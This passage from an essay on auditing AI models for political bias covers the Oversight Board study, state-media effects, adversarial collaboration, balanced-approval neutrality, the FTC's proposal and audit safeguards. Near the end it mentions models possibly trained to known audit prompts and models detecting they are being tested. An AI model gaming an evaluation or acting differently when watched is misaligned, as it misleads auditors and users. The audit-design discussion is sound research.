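Critics have mostly questioned the Board's motives and powers. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) points out that the Board has long wanted to work with companies other than Meta, that none has publicly shown interest, and that it has no formal way to influence them. The Board therefore benefits from showing that AI companies need advice like its own. Its dependence on Meta's money seems less worrying here, because Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had one of the clearest gaps in the study.

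Calvert defends the audit and highlights the 45% refusal rate for China. He contrasts the audit with the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on ideological distortion, in which all but one of the examples are hypothetical. That contrast is fair, but data alone cannot separate the effects of a country's laws from those of its type of regime.

The developers have said almost nothing about the study. Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Associated Press also got no immediate answers. Its story, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), opens with what "Anthropic's chatbot" will and will not write. However, the Board tested the underlying models rather than the chatbots, using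 a generic system prompt and switching off the cloud providers' extra safety filters. The developers could reasonably answer that their products may behave differently, but they would need to publish their own results to show it.

### Other studies of models and media freedom

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for a related pattern in many more countries. They selected 37 countries, such as Thailand, Iceland and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. For each country they asked about 134 political questions in its own language and in English, and a judge model decided which answer was more favourable to the country's leaders and institutions. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press-freedom scores.

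In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers were more favourable in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. The pattern held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison. It also held with other measures of media freedom, so it is unlikely to depend on a slant in one index, although the indices may share one.

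A rule about languages gives the auditor much less discretion to pick convenient countries than the Board had. It also excludes most places that share a major language. Only Japan, Thailand and Turkey appear on both lists.

Waight and colleagues suggest that state media content ends up in the text that models are trained on. To test its effect, they trained a small Llama model further on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 news articles scripted by the government, the model gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects, so the change did not come only from training on more Chinese text. The experiment shows that such training can change a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much it has changed those of commercial models, whose training data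 are secret.

The main results come from models that companies have since retired. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers report that the findings also hold for newer models, including GPT-5.5. This later analysis leaves out every question that a model refused in either language, according to the study's companion website, *Cross-National Audit*. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the analysis covers much less of DeepSeek's behaviour.

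This work makes the Board's general concern more plausible but does not replicate the Board's finding. Waight and colleagues' value audit compares languages, while the Board's main result is about refusals in English. A model could praise a government in its national language and still write a flyer against it in English. State propaganda in the training data also would not easily explain why a model cites Thai law when refusing an English-language request about Thailand's king.

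*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examines which news outlets AI systems cite. In 16 countries, when users asked in the national language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. The gap arose mainly because commercial outlets received only 0.61 times the citations their traffic would predict, while state outlets received almost exactly their share (1.01 times). Paywalls may explain part of this, since state outlets often have none. Russia and China account for most of the effect, so the study would probably have found little if its list of countries had excluded them.

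The closest test of the Board's finding is *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), in which Liu, Yu and colleagues gave ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. The fictional setting, a control the Board lacked, shows how often a model refuses to help with a protest when no real government is involved.

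Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it would help people to organise. Organising affected the Chinese models' refusals more than criticism did, and these models often refused to help even with peaceful rallies in support of the government. The Board found that most models refused requests for protest flyers more often than requests for limericks. Some of the Board's 34% may therefore reflect caution about protests in certain countries rather than protection of their leaders. Requests for flyers supporting Xi Jinping or the Thai king would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

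## Adversarial collaboration: opponents write the list together

The LessWrong author who objected to the Washington Post's questions removed some of them after the Post had published, when it was already clear which ones produced left-leaning answers. In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect opposite results argue about which questions to include before the study begins. They design the study together and agree in advance what each result would mean.

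### How the method works

According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman took up the method because he was frustrated with debates where scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. He and two colleagues presented it as new in 2001. An *Erratum* later that year acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done something similar in 1988, in a dispute about goal-setting.

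The 2001 paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, includes a protocol for other researchers. Its main steps are:

1. The opponents agree on the question that divides them.
2. Each side predicts the results and says which results would change its mind, at least to some extent.
3. They agree on a test that could produce those results.
4. A neutral arbiter records the predictions, settles disagreements and keeps control of the data.
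5. They publish together, adding separate discussions if they still disagree.

The protocol also plans for a side that doesn't accept the results. Each side can propose one more experiment after seeing the first results, and if one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with only the other.

Only an adversarial collaboration requires the opponents' agreement before the study goes ahead. A peer reviewer can object to a topic list but can rarely change it because, as *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* points out, most scholarly criticism arrives after the research is finished. The same paper describes "red teams", in which researchers play devil's advocate to find errors in each other's work, but they need not believe the opposing view. A balanced panel scores answers to questions that someone else wrote. In a consultation, the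 auditor asks opponents for advice but can ignore it.

### What past collaborations achieved

Mellers and her colleagues studied a well-known error in reasoning. People read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, then estimate how many of 100 people like her are bank tellers, or how many are bank tellers and feminists. There can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, but people often give the feminist bank tellers the higher number.

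Kahneman thought people make this error because Linda resembles a typical feminist. Ralph Hertwig thought the word "and" might be to blame, because "bank tellers and feminists" can also mean everyone who is one or the other. He predicted that the error would disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman predicted that it would not. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data from separate groups of students for each phrase. The experiments also varied how many other occupations or groups, such as high school teachers, the students had to estimate. The table gives the average estimates:

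| Phrase | One other item | No other items | Five other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The initial experiment, which included one extra item, favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed removing the extra item, and the error disappeared when the question used his phrase. Kahneman proposed using five extra items and asking students to rank them all first, and the error came back. Each side's follow-up experiment supported its own view.

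The extra items were only filler, but Hertwig concluded that a researcher could apparently make the error appear or disappear by choosing which ones to include. The last experiment also used students at a different university and smaller groups, so the extra items may not explain the whole change. Still, an auditor who puts several topics in one conversation could have the same problem, which is a good reason to send each request separately.

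Neither man gave up his theory, but Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid it under some conditions. Kahneman called the result of Hertwig's experiment a complete surprise. A later replication mostly favored Kahneman's view. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a 2021 study found the error again with Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation, but did not find the error with a second character, James.

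A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and arises mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to agree on three sets of predictions, with criteria for passing and failing. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the results were published.

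The results appeared in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Neutral teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but the second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchronised activity between areas at the back of the brain, but the teams did not find it. Each theory also made some correct predictions.

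According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the group declined to declare a winner, and supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. But the two camps kept working together. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who support integrated information theory, and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory, co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026). It describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice.

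The collaboration closest to a political audit is a 2023 review of gender bias in academic science by Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams, who had disagreed about the subject. They examined six areas and found that women on the tenure track did about as well as men in grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, and better in hiring. They found bias against women in teaching ratings and salaries. A researcher who studied only hiring and one who studied only teaching ratings would have reached opposite conclusions, so the agreement to cover all six areas mattered a great deal.

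There is little evidence on how often participants change their minds. The two experimental projects produced narrower claims and better tests rather than changes of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 collaborations. They reported mostly minor personal conflicts and high-quality results, but also more work at the start than in an ordinary project. Scholars who agree to work with an opponent are probably easier to work with than those who refuse, so auditors may have a worse experience than these scholars did.

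Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock are leading advocates of the method. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, they and other psychologists argue that it can turn adversaries into sparring partners and discourage caricature and personal attacks. When a dispute is about values, they suggest testing the factual assumptions behind it. This suits AI audits well, because a landlord and a tenant who may never agree on whether a chatbot should favour rent caps can still agree on how to test whether it does.

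A sceptic may object that the losing side will always find an excuse. Ferrante and colleagues concede that theorists could change their claims about where consciousness occurs in the brain and keep the mathematical core of their theory. Auditors would find this harder, because a claim such as "this model refuses conservative requests more often" doesn't rest on a deeper theory. They could still blame the wording or the judge, so the opponents need to approve both in advance too.

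### Balanced judges and the list they are given

None of the best-known audits of AI values used the whole method, and there may be no published audit that did. Some used one part of it by having people from both parties judge the answers.

The largest of these is by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers whose questions the Washington Post reused. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers, which gave 180,126 judgments. Harrison reports that users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats saw a slant too, though a weaker one than Republicans did, so the result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint.

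The researchers set all the questions except the prompts that respondents suggested. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes their explanation that the topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot resolve. This makes it less likely that people were mistaking accurate information for slant. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall adds that they began with questions that did not lean towards either side. These choices are sensible, but they limit the study to how models handle neutrally worded disputes about values, rather than politics in general.

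Collecting about 6,000 judgments per question cannot make up for having only 30 questions, and neither can sending more requests on the same topics. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. Even if the researchers had drawn those topics at random from a much larger set, the share of that set on which the model leans left could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

A more balanced panel would not help either, because the slant it reports depends on which questions it judges. If the same 10,007 people had judged only the 18 questions on which nearly all the models seemed left-leaning, they would have reported a stronger slant than they did on all 30, and a weaker one if they had judged only the other 12.

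Companies that rate news outlets have the same problem. At Ad Fontes Media, analysts from the left, the centre and the right score each article together. AllSides surveys readers of different political views without telling them which outlet they are reading. Both methods reduce the influence of any one rater's politics, but the rating still depends on which articles the raters see, because an outlet could be fair about taxes and slanted about immigration.

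Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users decide which posts need a correction, write the notes and rate each other's. The system favours notes that users who usually disagree with each other find helpful. An AI audit could also let its participants decide what gets checked, which most panels don't do.

### Answers that both sides accept

Balanced judges are more useful for deciding what counts as a neutral answer. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that a model should give the answer that the largest possible share of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, with that share equal on both sides. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval". It resembles Wikipedia's policy that people in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views fairly.

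Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on 20 issues. They collected replies from five models to prompts that ranged from neutral questions to angry ones, most of them taken from Reddit posts. They also had GPT-5.4 write one-sided replies and balanced ones that gave each side a short paragraph. Each of 7,434 Americans rated four replies by how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means that people agreed on average.

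| Reply | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

To find the most neutral reply, Stray and colleagues first discard any reply if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. This prevents a reply from winning by being equally unpopular with both sides. From those that remain, they pick the one with the smallest gap between the sides. When applied to the averages in the table, this rule discards Grok's default reply, because both sides preferred the balanced one, which then wins easily. The study applied the rule to each issue separately, and balanced replies won on 60% of the issues.

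People liked balanced replies surprisingly close to as much as replies that argued their own side. Average approval was less than 10% lower on both sides, although it was 26% lower among conservatives on abortion. Some people reject the idea of balance altogether. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

Stray and colleagues chose questions about values rather than facts because people can approve of an inaccurate answer. They picked the issues by hand, guided partly by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's topics, so the two studies are not independent checks on each other's lists.

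Their results show how much the list matters even when both sides judge. On average, liberals liked the default replies of four of the five models better than conservatives did, but most of the models did better with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech. Grok did better with liberals on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and with conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy.

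Equal approval could also help auditors choose topics. Before testing any model, they could show several candidate lists to people on each side and use the one with the highest approval from both. This would reveal a list that one side finds obviously unfair. But most voters don't know where a model behaves badly, so they could approve a list that misses its worst faults. Opponents who study the models are more likely to know which topics would expose those faults.

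### Letting opponents nominate topics

Suppose Dana thinks a model refuses conservative requests more often than progressive ones. Eli disagrees and thinks it does the reverse on many topics. Each nominates 100 topics and predicts the results for both lists. An arbiter draws 25 topics at random from each list and tests them with mirrored prompts, using wording and a judge that Dana and Eli have both approved.

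The arbiter then reports the results separately for each nominator. The table gives three possible outcomes, in percentage points. A positive number means the model refused conservative requests more often.

| Outcome | Dana's topics | Eli's topics | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +18 | +15 | The model disadvantages conservatives, even on Eli's topics |
| B | +1 | −2 | The model treats the sides about equally, even on Dana's topics |
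| C | +20 | −12 | The direction of the bias depends on the topic |

If the gaps on individual topics have a standard deviation of 25 points, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7. The 3-point differences in outcomes A and B could easily be due to chance, but the 32-point difference in outcome C almost certainly is not.

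When the two scores agree, the result does not depend much on which of these two people chose the topics. A score is more persuasive when it contradicts the person who chose its topics. In outcome A, for example, a gap of 15 points on Eli's topics should worry the developer more than a gap of 18 on Dana's, because Eli was looking for evidence of the opposite. Agreement is weaker evidence about topics that neither of them nominated. If both are Americans interested in domestic politics, they may never think to ask about the king of Thailand.

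Outcome C would mean that both nominators knew which topics would reveal bias, and that a single summary score would be misleading. The simple average of the two scores is +4, but if users ask about Eli's topics three times as often as Dana's, the average weighted by use is −4. The audit should report that the model disadvantages conservatives on one set of topics and progressives on another, and name the topics so that the developer knows what to fix.

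If Dana had predicted a gap of +20 on both lists, outcome C would show that she was right about her own topics but wrong about how far the problem extends. Without a recorded prediction, she could say afterwards that her claim covered only her own topics.

The liberal and conservative groups that rate members of Congress already do part of this, since each group picks its own votes and anyone can compare the scores. But they don't choose votes at random from a longer list or commit in advance to what a result would mean, and they publish separately.

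### Who counts as a side

Dana and Eli represent two positions, but many disputes have more. Stray and colleagues found that their participants' views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main divide between liberals and conservatives. Many also took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. A Democrat and a Republican could therefore agree on a list that leaves out issues that divide people within their own parties.

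Adding sides helps, but only up to a point. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five groups. He and his colleagues suggest using survey data to find them, with a method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group making up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. With five sides, the threshold is 20%.

That threshold would exclude many of the people with the most at stake. Transgender people make up far less than 20% of the population, yet one of the 20 issues in the study was whether transgender athletes must compete according to their sex at birth. Equal approval gives a small side the same weight as a large one, but only if someone has first recognized it as a side. In a nomination audit, a small group could have its own list and score. This would be better than adding a few of its topics to a larger list, because a random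 draw from that list might miss them.

### Strategic nominations

Nominators will try to win. Dana could test the model privately and nominate only the topics it failed on. She could also split one complaint into 30 topics, so that one fault dominates her list. Eli could fill his list with topics such as road repairs, where the model has no reason to treat anyone differently.

Reporting a separate score for each nominator's topics limits the damage from a slanted list, because the list affects only that score and readers can see what is on it. The arbiter can merge near-duplicate topics before the draw and require evidence that people disagree about each topic, such as a survey or a parliamentary vote. Closing nominations before the developer releases the model would make nominators' private testing less useful, although a new model often has the same faults as the previous one.

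Dana can still publicise her own score and ignore Eli's, but a joint publication at least puts both scores in the same document, where a journalist can find them.

### Governments that will not take part

Some parties to a dispute will refuse to join. The Chinese government is unlikely to nominate topics for an American audit of DeepSeek, and the US government may be no more willing to help a Chinese auditor test American models. Waiting for every government to agree would give each one a veto.

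If a government refuses to take part, an auditor can use a substitute, such as the Chinese press, from which Lim and Röttger took American topics. But this is no longer an adversarial collaboration, because there is no opponent to predict a result, approve a judge or concede a point afterwards. Exiles and foreign experts can do those things, but the government will not feel bound by what they agreed. The honest course is to publish the invitation and the refusal along with the results, much as Mellers and colleagues recommend when one side withdraws.

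### Cost and speed

A full collaboration may be too slow to keep up with new AI models. The consciousness researchers took two years to go from a published plan to published results, and a developer can release several models in that time. Hall also told Harrison in 2025 that surveys as large as his own were too expensive to run regularly, and that AI models could not yet accurately predict how people would judge an answer.

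Nominating topics takes much less work than either. Most of the work goes into negotiating the rules, the wording and the choice of judge, and the opponents can reuse all of these when a new model comes out. With 100 topics on each list and 25 drawn each time, Dana and Eli could audit four models without repeating a topic.

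## What would make an audit credible to opposed sides

Accuracy, trust and fair procedure are separate goals, and an auditor may achieve one without the others. Suppose Dana and Eli publish a joint audit showing that the model refuses conservative requests more often on both of their lists. Some people on Eli's side may think the result is wrong. Others may distrust anyone who works with Dana, or object to how the two ran the audit.

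An audit is accurate if its result is close to the true result for its stated reference set. It is trusted if people on both sides believe it. It is fair to the loser if the side that dislikes the result has no good grounds to complain, because the auditor made the important choices by rules that this side had accepted, or had no good reason to reject, before anyone knew the result.

A developer's private audit could be accurate and still convince nobody outside the company. Both sides might trust the Political Compass Test because they have known it for years, even though it exaggerates the lean of some models. If an arbiter draws topics at random from a list that both sides approved, the result will occasionally be misleading by chance, even though the procedure treated both sides fairly.

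Auditors can achieve accuracy, within a margin of error, once they name a reference set. They can also prevent most legitimate complaints, because these depend on what auditors do before they see the results. They have little control over whether opposed sides trust the audit, since a party that benefits from rejecting it can do so however well the auditor behaved. An auditor who put trust first would be tempted to report that every model is roughly balanced, because that result upsets the fewest people. It makes more sense to aim for accuracy and fairness, and accept that trust may come slowly or not at all.

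### Openly partial audits

Many people would reply that no audit can be neutral, so auditors should stop pretending otherwise. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, make a similar argument about the models themselves in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). Developers have to make choices to turn a trained model into a useful one, so there is no unaltered, purely factual version to go back to. Auditors have to make choices too, so on this view a conservative group and a progressive group should each publish an audit with its politics declared, and readers should compare the two.

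If two openly partial auditors from opposed sides agree, their agreement is more persuasive than one body's assurance that it is neutral. If they disagree, readers learn which topics the dispute depends on. But an auditor who miscounts refusals or writes unfair prompts is still at fault, even though there is no neutral reference set of topics. Both auditors can also overlook the same subject, and many readers will only see the audit from their own side. Using two partial auditors works best if they publish their results topic by topic in a common format, so that anyone can combine them.

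### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In July 2026 the dispute over who decides what counts as bias became a legal one. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. President Trump had ordered the agency to issue such a statement the previous December. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm, the FTC reasons roughly as follows:

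1. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to give the best answers they can.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect answers that hidden ideological aims have not distorted.
3. A company that steers its model towards such aims without telling users may be deceiving them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.

The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to produce "ideologically motivated distortions" to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary errors would not count. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims, but the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent.

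The proposal also targets state laws. The FTC argues that Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into changing their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict.

America First Legal, a conservative group founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the policy "in full", according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The group argues that consumers would not expect a model sold as useful and reliable to take "overwhelmingly liberal positions". Auditors disagree about the extent to which models take such positions, and the answer depends partly on which topics an audit covers.

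*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, calls the proposal "an important step". The think tank wants the FTC to cover foreign propaganda too, and to have companies tell users when an answer relies on an adversary's state media. Its own AI fellow, Leah Siskind, was much harsher when she spoke to CyberScoop, dismissing "petty squabbles about which AI model is more woke".

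Most of the more than 300 comments were critical, and the critics came from both left and right. Some dispute the first premise. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, point out that OpenAI states an aim, not a guarantee of objectivity, when it says it is "working hard" to make its systems more reliable. Encyclopedias have promised far more, including one from 1922 that claimed to be free of "prejudice or bias of any kind", yet the FTC has never policed an encyclopedia's objectivity. In 2004, the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not do so without judging the news itself.

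The libertarian Cato Institute disputes the second premise, arguing that Americans disagree so much about race, immigration, guns and other issues that any answer a model gives will fall short of some large group's expectations. This is a good objection to any standard of bias that depends on what "the consumer" expects, but it is weaker when a company hides a deliberate attempt to change users' minds.

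To apply the third premise, the FTC would need a way to measure distortion. Cato asks whether the agency would question every model on every contentious issue, and what it would do if a model favoured one view because the evidence did. According to Szóka and colleagues, the FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line may be hard to draw, but says a system forced "to prioritize a singular ideological objective over all else" crosses it. That example might settle an extreme case, but it would not help with a model that refuses conservative requests five percentage points more often than progressive ones.

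Some critics on both sides object to any government agency judging AI speech. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), a lawyer for the free-market group warns against a "Federal Truth Commission". In Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), a lawyer for the left-leaning media group accuses the agency of appointing itself "judge and jury over AI content". Both sides also worry about what the FTC might do under the next administration. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagine it punishing what a model says about climate science or vaccines, and Cato imagines it penalising a model for emphasising biological sex.

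The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), joined by those of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, argues that a model can be biased before anyone adjusts it. They say that if a hiring tool has learned to screen out older applicants, correcting it makes it fairer without making it less accurate. The FTC, by contrast, is suspicious of the correction.

These groups' comments point to such different topics that the same model could pass an audit based on one group's comments and fail an audit based on another's. An auditor who followed the FTC's examples would ask about historical injustice and equity. One who followed the attorneys general would test decisions about jobs, housing and loans, and one who followed FDD would test answers about foreign conflicts for signs of state media.

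Comments closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date.

### Rules for what the government buys

The federal government also sets conditions on the AI models it buys. Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" bars agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and the White House budget office followed it with a memo on "Unbiased AI Principles" in December.

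The order lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as examples of what it objects to. People associate all five with the left. An agency that took its topics from this list could detect whether a model promotes these ideas, but not whether it flatters the president or repeats conservative errors. To test for neutrality, the agency would also need a matching list from the administration's critics.

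Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the order may be lawful for the government's own purchases, because a government can generally choose which speech it pays for. They object to applying the same list to products that private people buy. But rules for government purchases may also shape those products. Purnell and Thierer (2026) argue in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* that companies generally can't build a separate version of a model for each state, so a large state's rules can become the national standard. The federal government, as the country's largest customer, might have the same effect. Developers could limit this by giving federal users a separate system prompt.

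### When the auditor can also punish

A mistaken audit is more serious coming from a regulator than from a newspaper, which can print a correction. Suppose a regulator tests 20 models a year, each on a new random sample of 25 topics, and investigates any model whose treatment of the two sides differs by more than 10 percentage points. If the gap varies between topics with a standard deviation of 25 points, a model with no overall bias has about a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. Even if all 20 models were unbiased, the regulator would have a 61% chance of investigating at least one.

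The regulator also chooses which companies to test. CyberScoop found that Anthropic, which has clashed with the Trump administration, appears more than half a dozen times in the FTC's footnotes, often as an example of ideological bias. The FTC does not mention that Elon Musk has publicly admitted to intervening when Grok's answers displeased him. Choosing companies based on what the regulator expects to find causes the same kind of bias as choosing topics that way.

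Even a proposal can change behaviour. In a letter asking the FTC to take public comments, TechFreedom (2026) quoted a federal advisory agency's warning that companies sometimes "feel that they have no choice other than to comply" with a policy statement. A developer that fears an investigation may make its model refuse more political requests from everyone, which would make the model more balanced but less useful to its users.

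An audit of answers can show that a model treats the two sides differently, but not whether the developer intended this, overlooked it or inherited it from the training data. The FTC's proposal depends on that distinction, so an audit could justify asking a company questions but could not justify punishing it.

Enforcement could make companies less open too. Publishing refusal rates for each party would give the regulator evidence to use against a company, so companies might prefer claims that are almost impossible to disprove, such as calling a model "truth-seeking". For these reasons, the body that writes the topic list should not be able to fine anyone. A regulator could still act on a specific false promise, such as a company advertising equal refusal rates when its own records show otherwise.

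### Six safeguards and their weaknesses

Critics of an audit usually complain that the auditor picked topics to get the result. If the auditor publishes the selection rule, as Waight and colleagues did with their language rule for picking countries, anyone can check whether the list follows from it. But the auditor may still have tried several rules and kept the most convenient one, or chosen a rule after seeing some results, as the LessWrong author did with the Washington Post's questions.

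To discourage auditors from choosing topics based on the results, registration has them file the topic selection rule, wording, judge and planned analysis with a third party before testing begins. This works less well for AI audits than for psychology experiments, because an AI auditor can privately test a draft list of topics on a model in an afternoon, without having to recruit participants. The auditor can make such early testing much harder by registering a rule that selects topics that do not exist yet, such as the next 200 motions that a parliament votes on.

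Drawing a secret random sample from a public pool of topics addresses the complaints that the auditor chose the list and that the developer knew it in advance. Critics can inspect the pool and propose additions, but nobody outside the audit knows which topics the auditor will use. To show that it did not keep drawing until it got a convenient sample, the auditor can first publish a cryptographic hash of a secret number, which commits it to that number without revealing it, and then combine the number with the result of a public lottery to make the draw. After the test, the auditor reveals the number so that anyone can repeat the calculation. A random sample still reproduces any slant in the pool, but letting opposing sides nominate the pool's topics would help.

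People also complain that whoever paid for an audit decided what it would find. To prevent this, one organisation can fund the audit, another can write the list of topics and a third can judge the answers. Meta's Oversight Board separated these roles only partly, since it both chose the places to test and ran the study. Separating them does little if all three organisations share the same politics, and a funder with no say over the topics can still decline to pay for next year's audit.

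Developers often object that an auditor tested the wrong version or misread the answers. A right of reply lets them raise such objections before publication, and it would probably have exposed the mislabelled table in the Oversight Board's study. But a developer with advance notice can fix the model's answers to the failed prompts and then say the audit is out of date. The auditor should therefore record the date and version of every answer, set a short deadline for the reply, and print it next to the findings without letting the developer veto the findings.

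The last safeguard, replication by a rival, answers the complaint that only people with an agenda find the bias. A rival who expects the opposite result repeats the audit with a new sample from the same pool. If the finding holds, critics can no longer blame the first auditor's politics. However, a determined rival can make almost any result disappear by changing enough details, so the rival should first repeat the original test exactly, then change one part at a time. The developer may also withdraw the model before the rival is ready.

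None of these safeguards works well alone. If an auditor can use only two, registration and the random sample from a public pool are probably the best choice, because they limit the auditor's discretion before any results exist.

### Training to known questions

Once an audit becomes well known, developers have a reason to train their models to pass it. If they do, the models behave best on the topics the auditor is most likely to ask about. The covariance in the formula for topic selection bias then favours the developer, and the audit makes the model look better than it is.

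Anthropic's newest models scored 99% on its even-handedness test after the company had published the paired prompts, so they may have been trained to the test. The models may really have improved, but The Stochastic Parrot's 36 new pairs are too few to rule out such training.

An auditor can check whether a developer has trained its model on the public topics by comparing the model's scores on public and secret topics from the same pool. If the model scores 99% on the public topics and 85% on the secret ones, the developer has probably trained it on the public ones or on something very similar. CAISI found a comparable gap between DeepSeek's scores on the capability tests it chose to publish and its scores on CAISI's own tests. The comparison works only while the secret topics stay secret, so the auditor should retire each one after publishing it.

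A large pool of topics makes it harder to train for the test without improving the model in general. If the pool has 1,000 topics and the auditor draws 100, a developer that has tuned its model on 200 of the topics can expect only about 20 of those to be drawn. Training on a known topic is not always bad. If a developer makes its model fairer on abortion because a famous test includes it, everyone who asks the model about abortion benefits. But it is harmful for the developer to present the score as evidence of how the model handles other topics.

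Secrecy also fails if the model can detect that it is being tested, and Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest it often can. An auditor can make detection less likely by wording requests the way ordinary users do.

### Rescoring under several weightings

Auditors can't settle which reference set is correct, but they can show how much the choice matters. To rescore an audit, they publish the result for every topic and then recalculate the headline figure with several sets of weights. Suppose an auditor finds these refusal rates for three invented models:

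| Topics | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and housing | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Immigration and gender | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Foreign governments | 10% | 40% | 16% |

The auditor then calculates each model's overall refusal rate under four weightings. The numbers in brackets are the weights for the three groups of topics, in the same order:

| Weighting | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
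| Equal weights (one third each) | 5.7% | 18.0% | 14.3% |
| What users ask about (70, 25, 5) | 3.2% | 7.3% | 13.0% |
| What voters care about (50, 40, 10) | 4.0% | 10.0% | 13.6% |
| What foreign correspondents ask about (10, 10, 80) | 8.7% | 33.4% | 15.5% |

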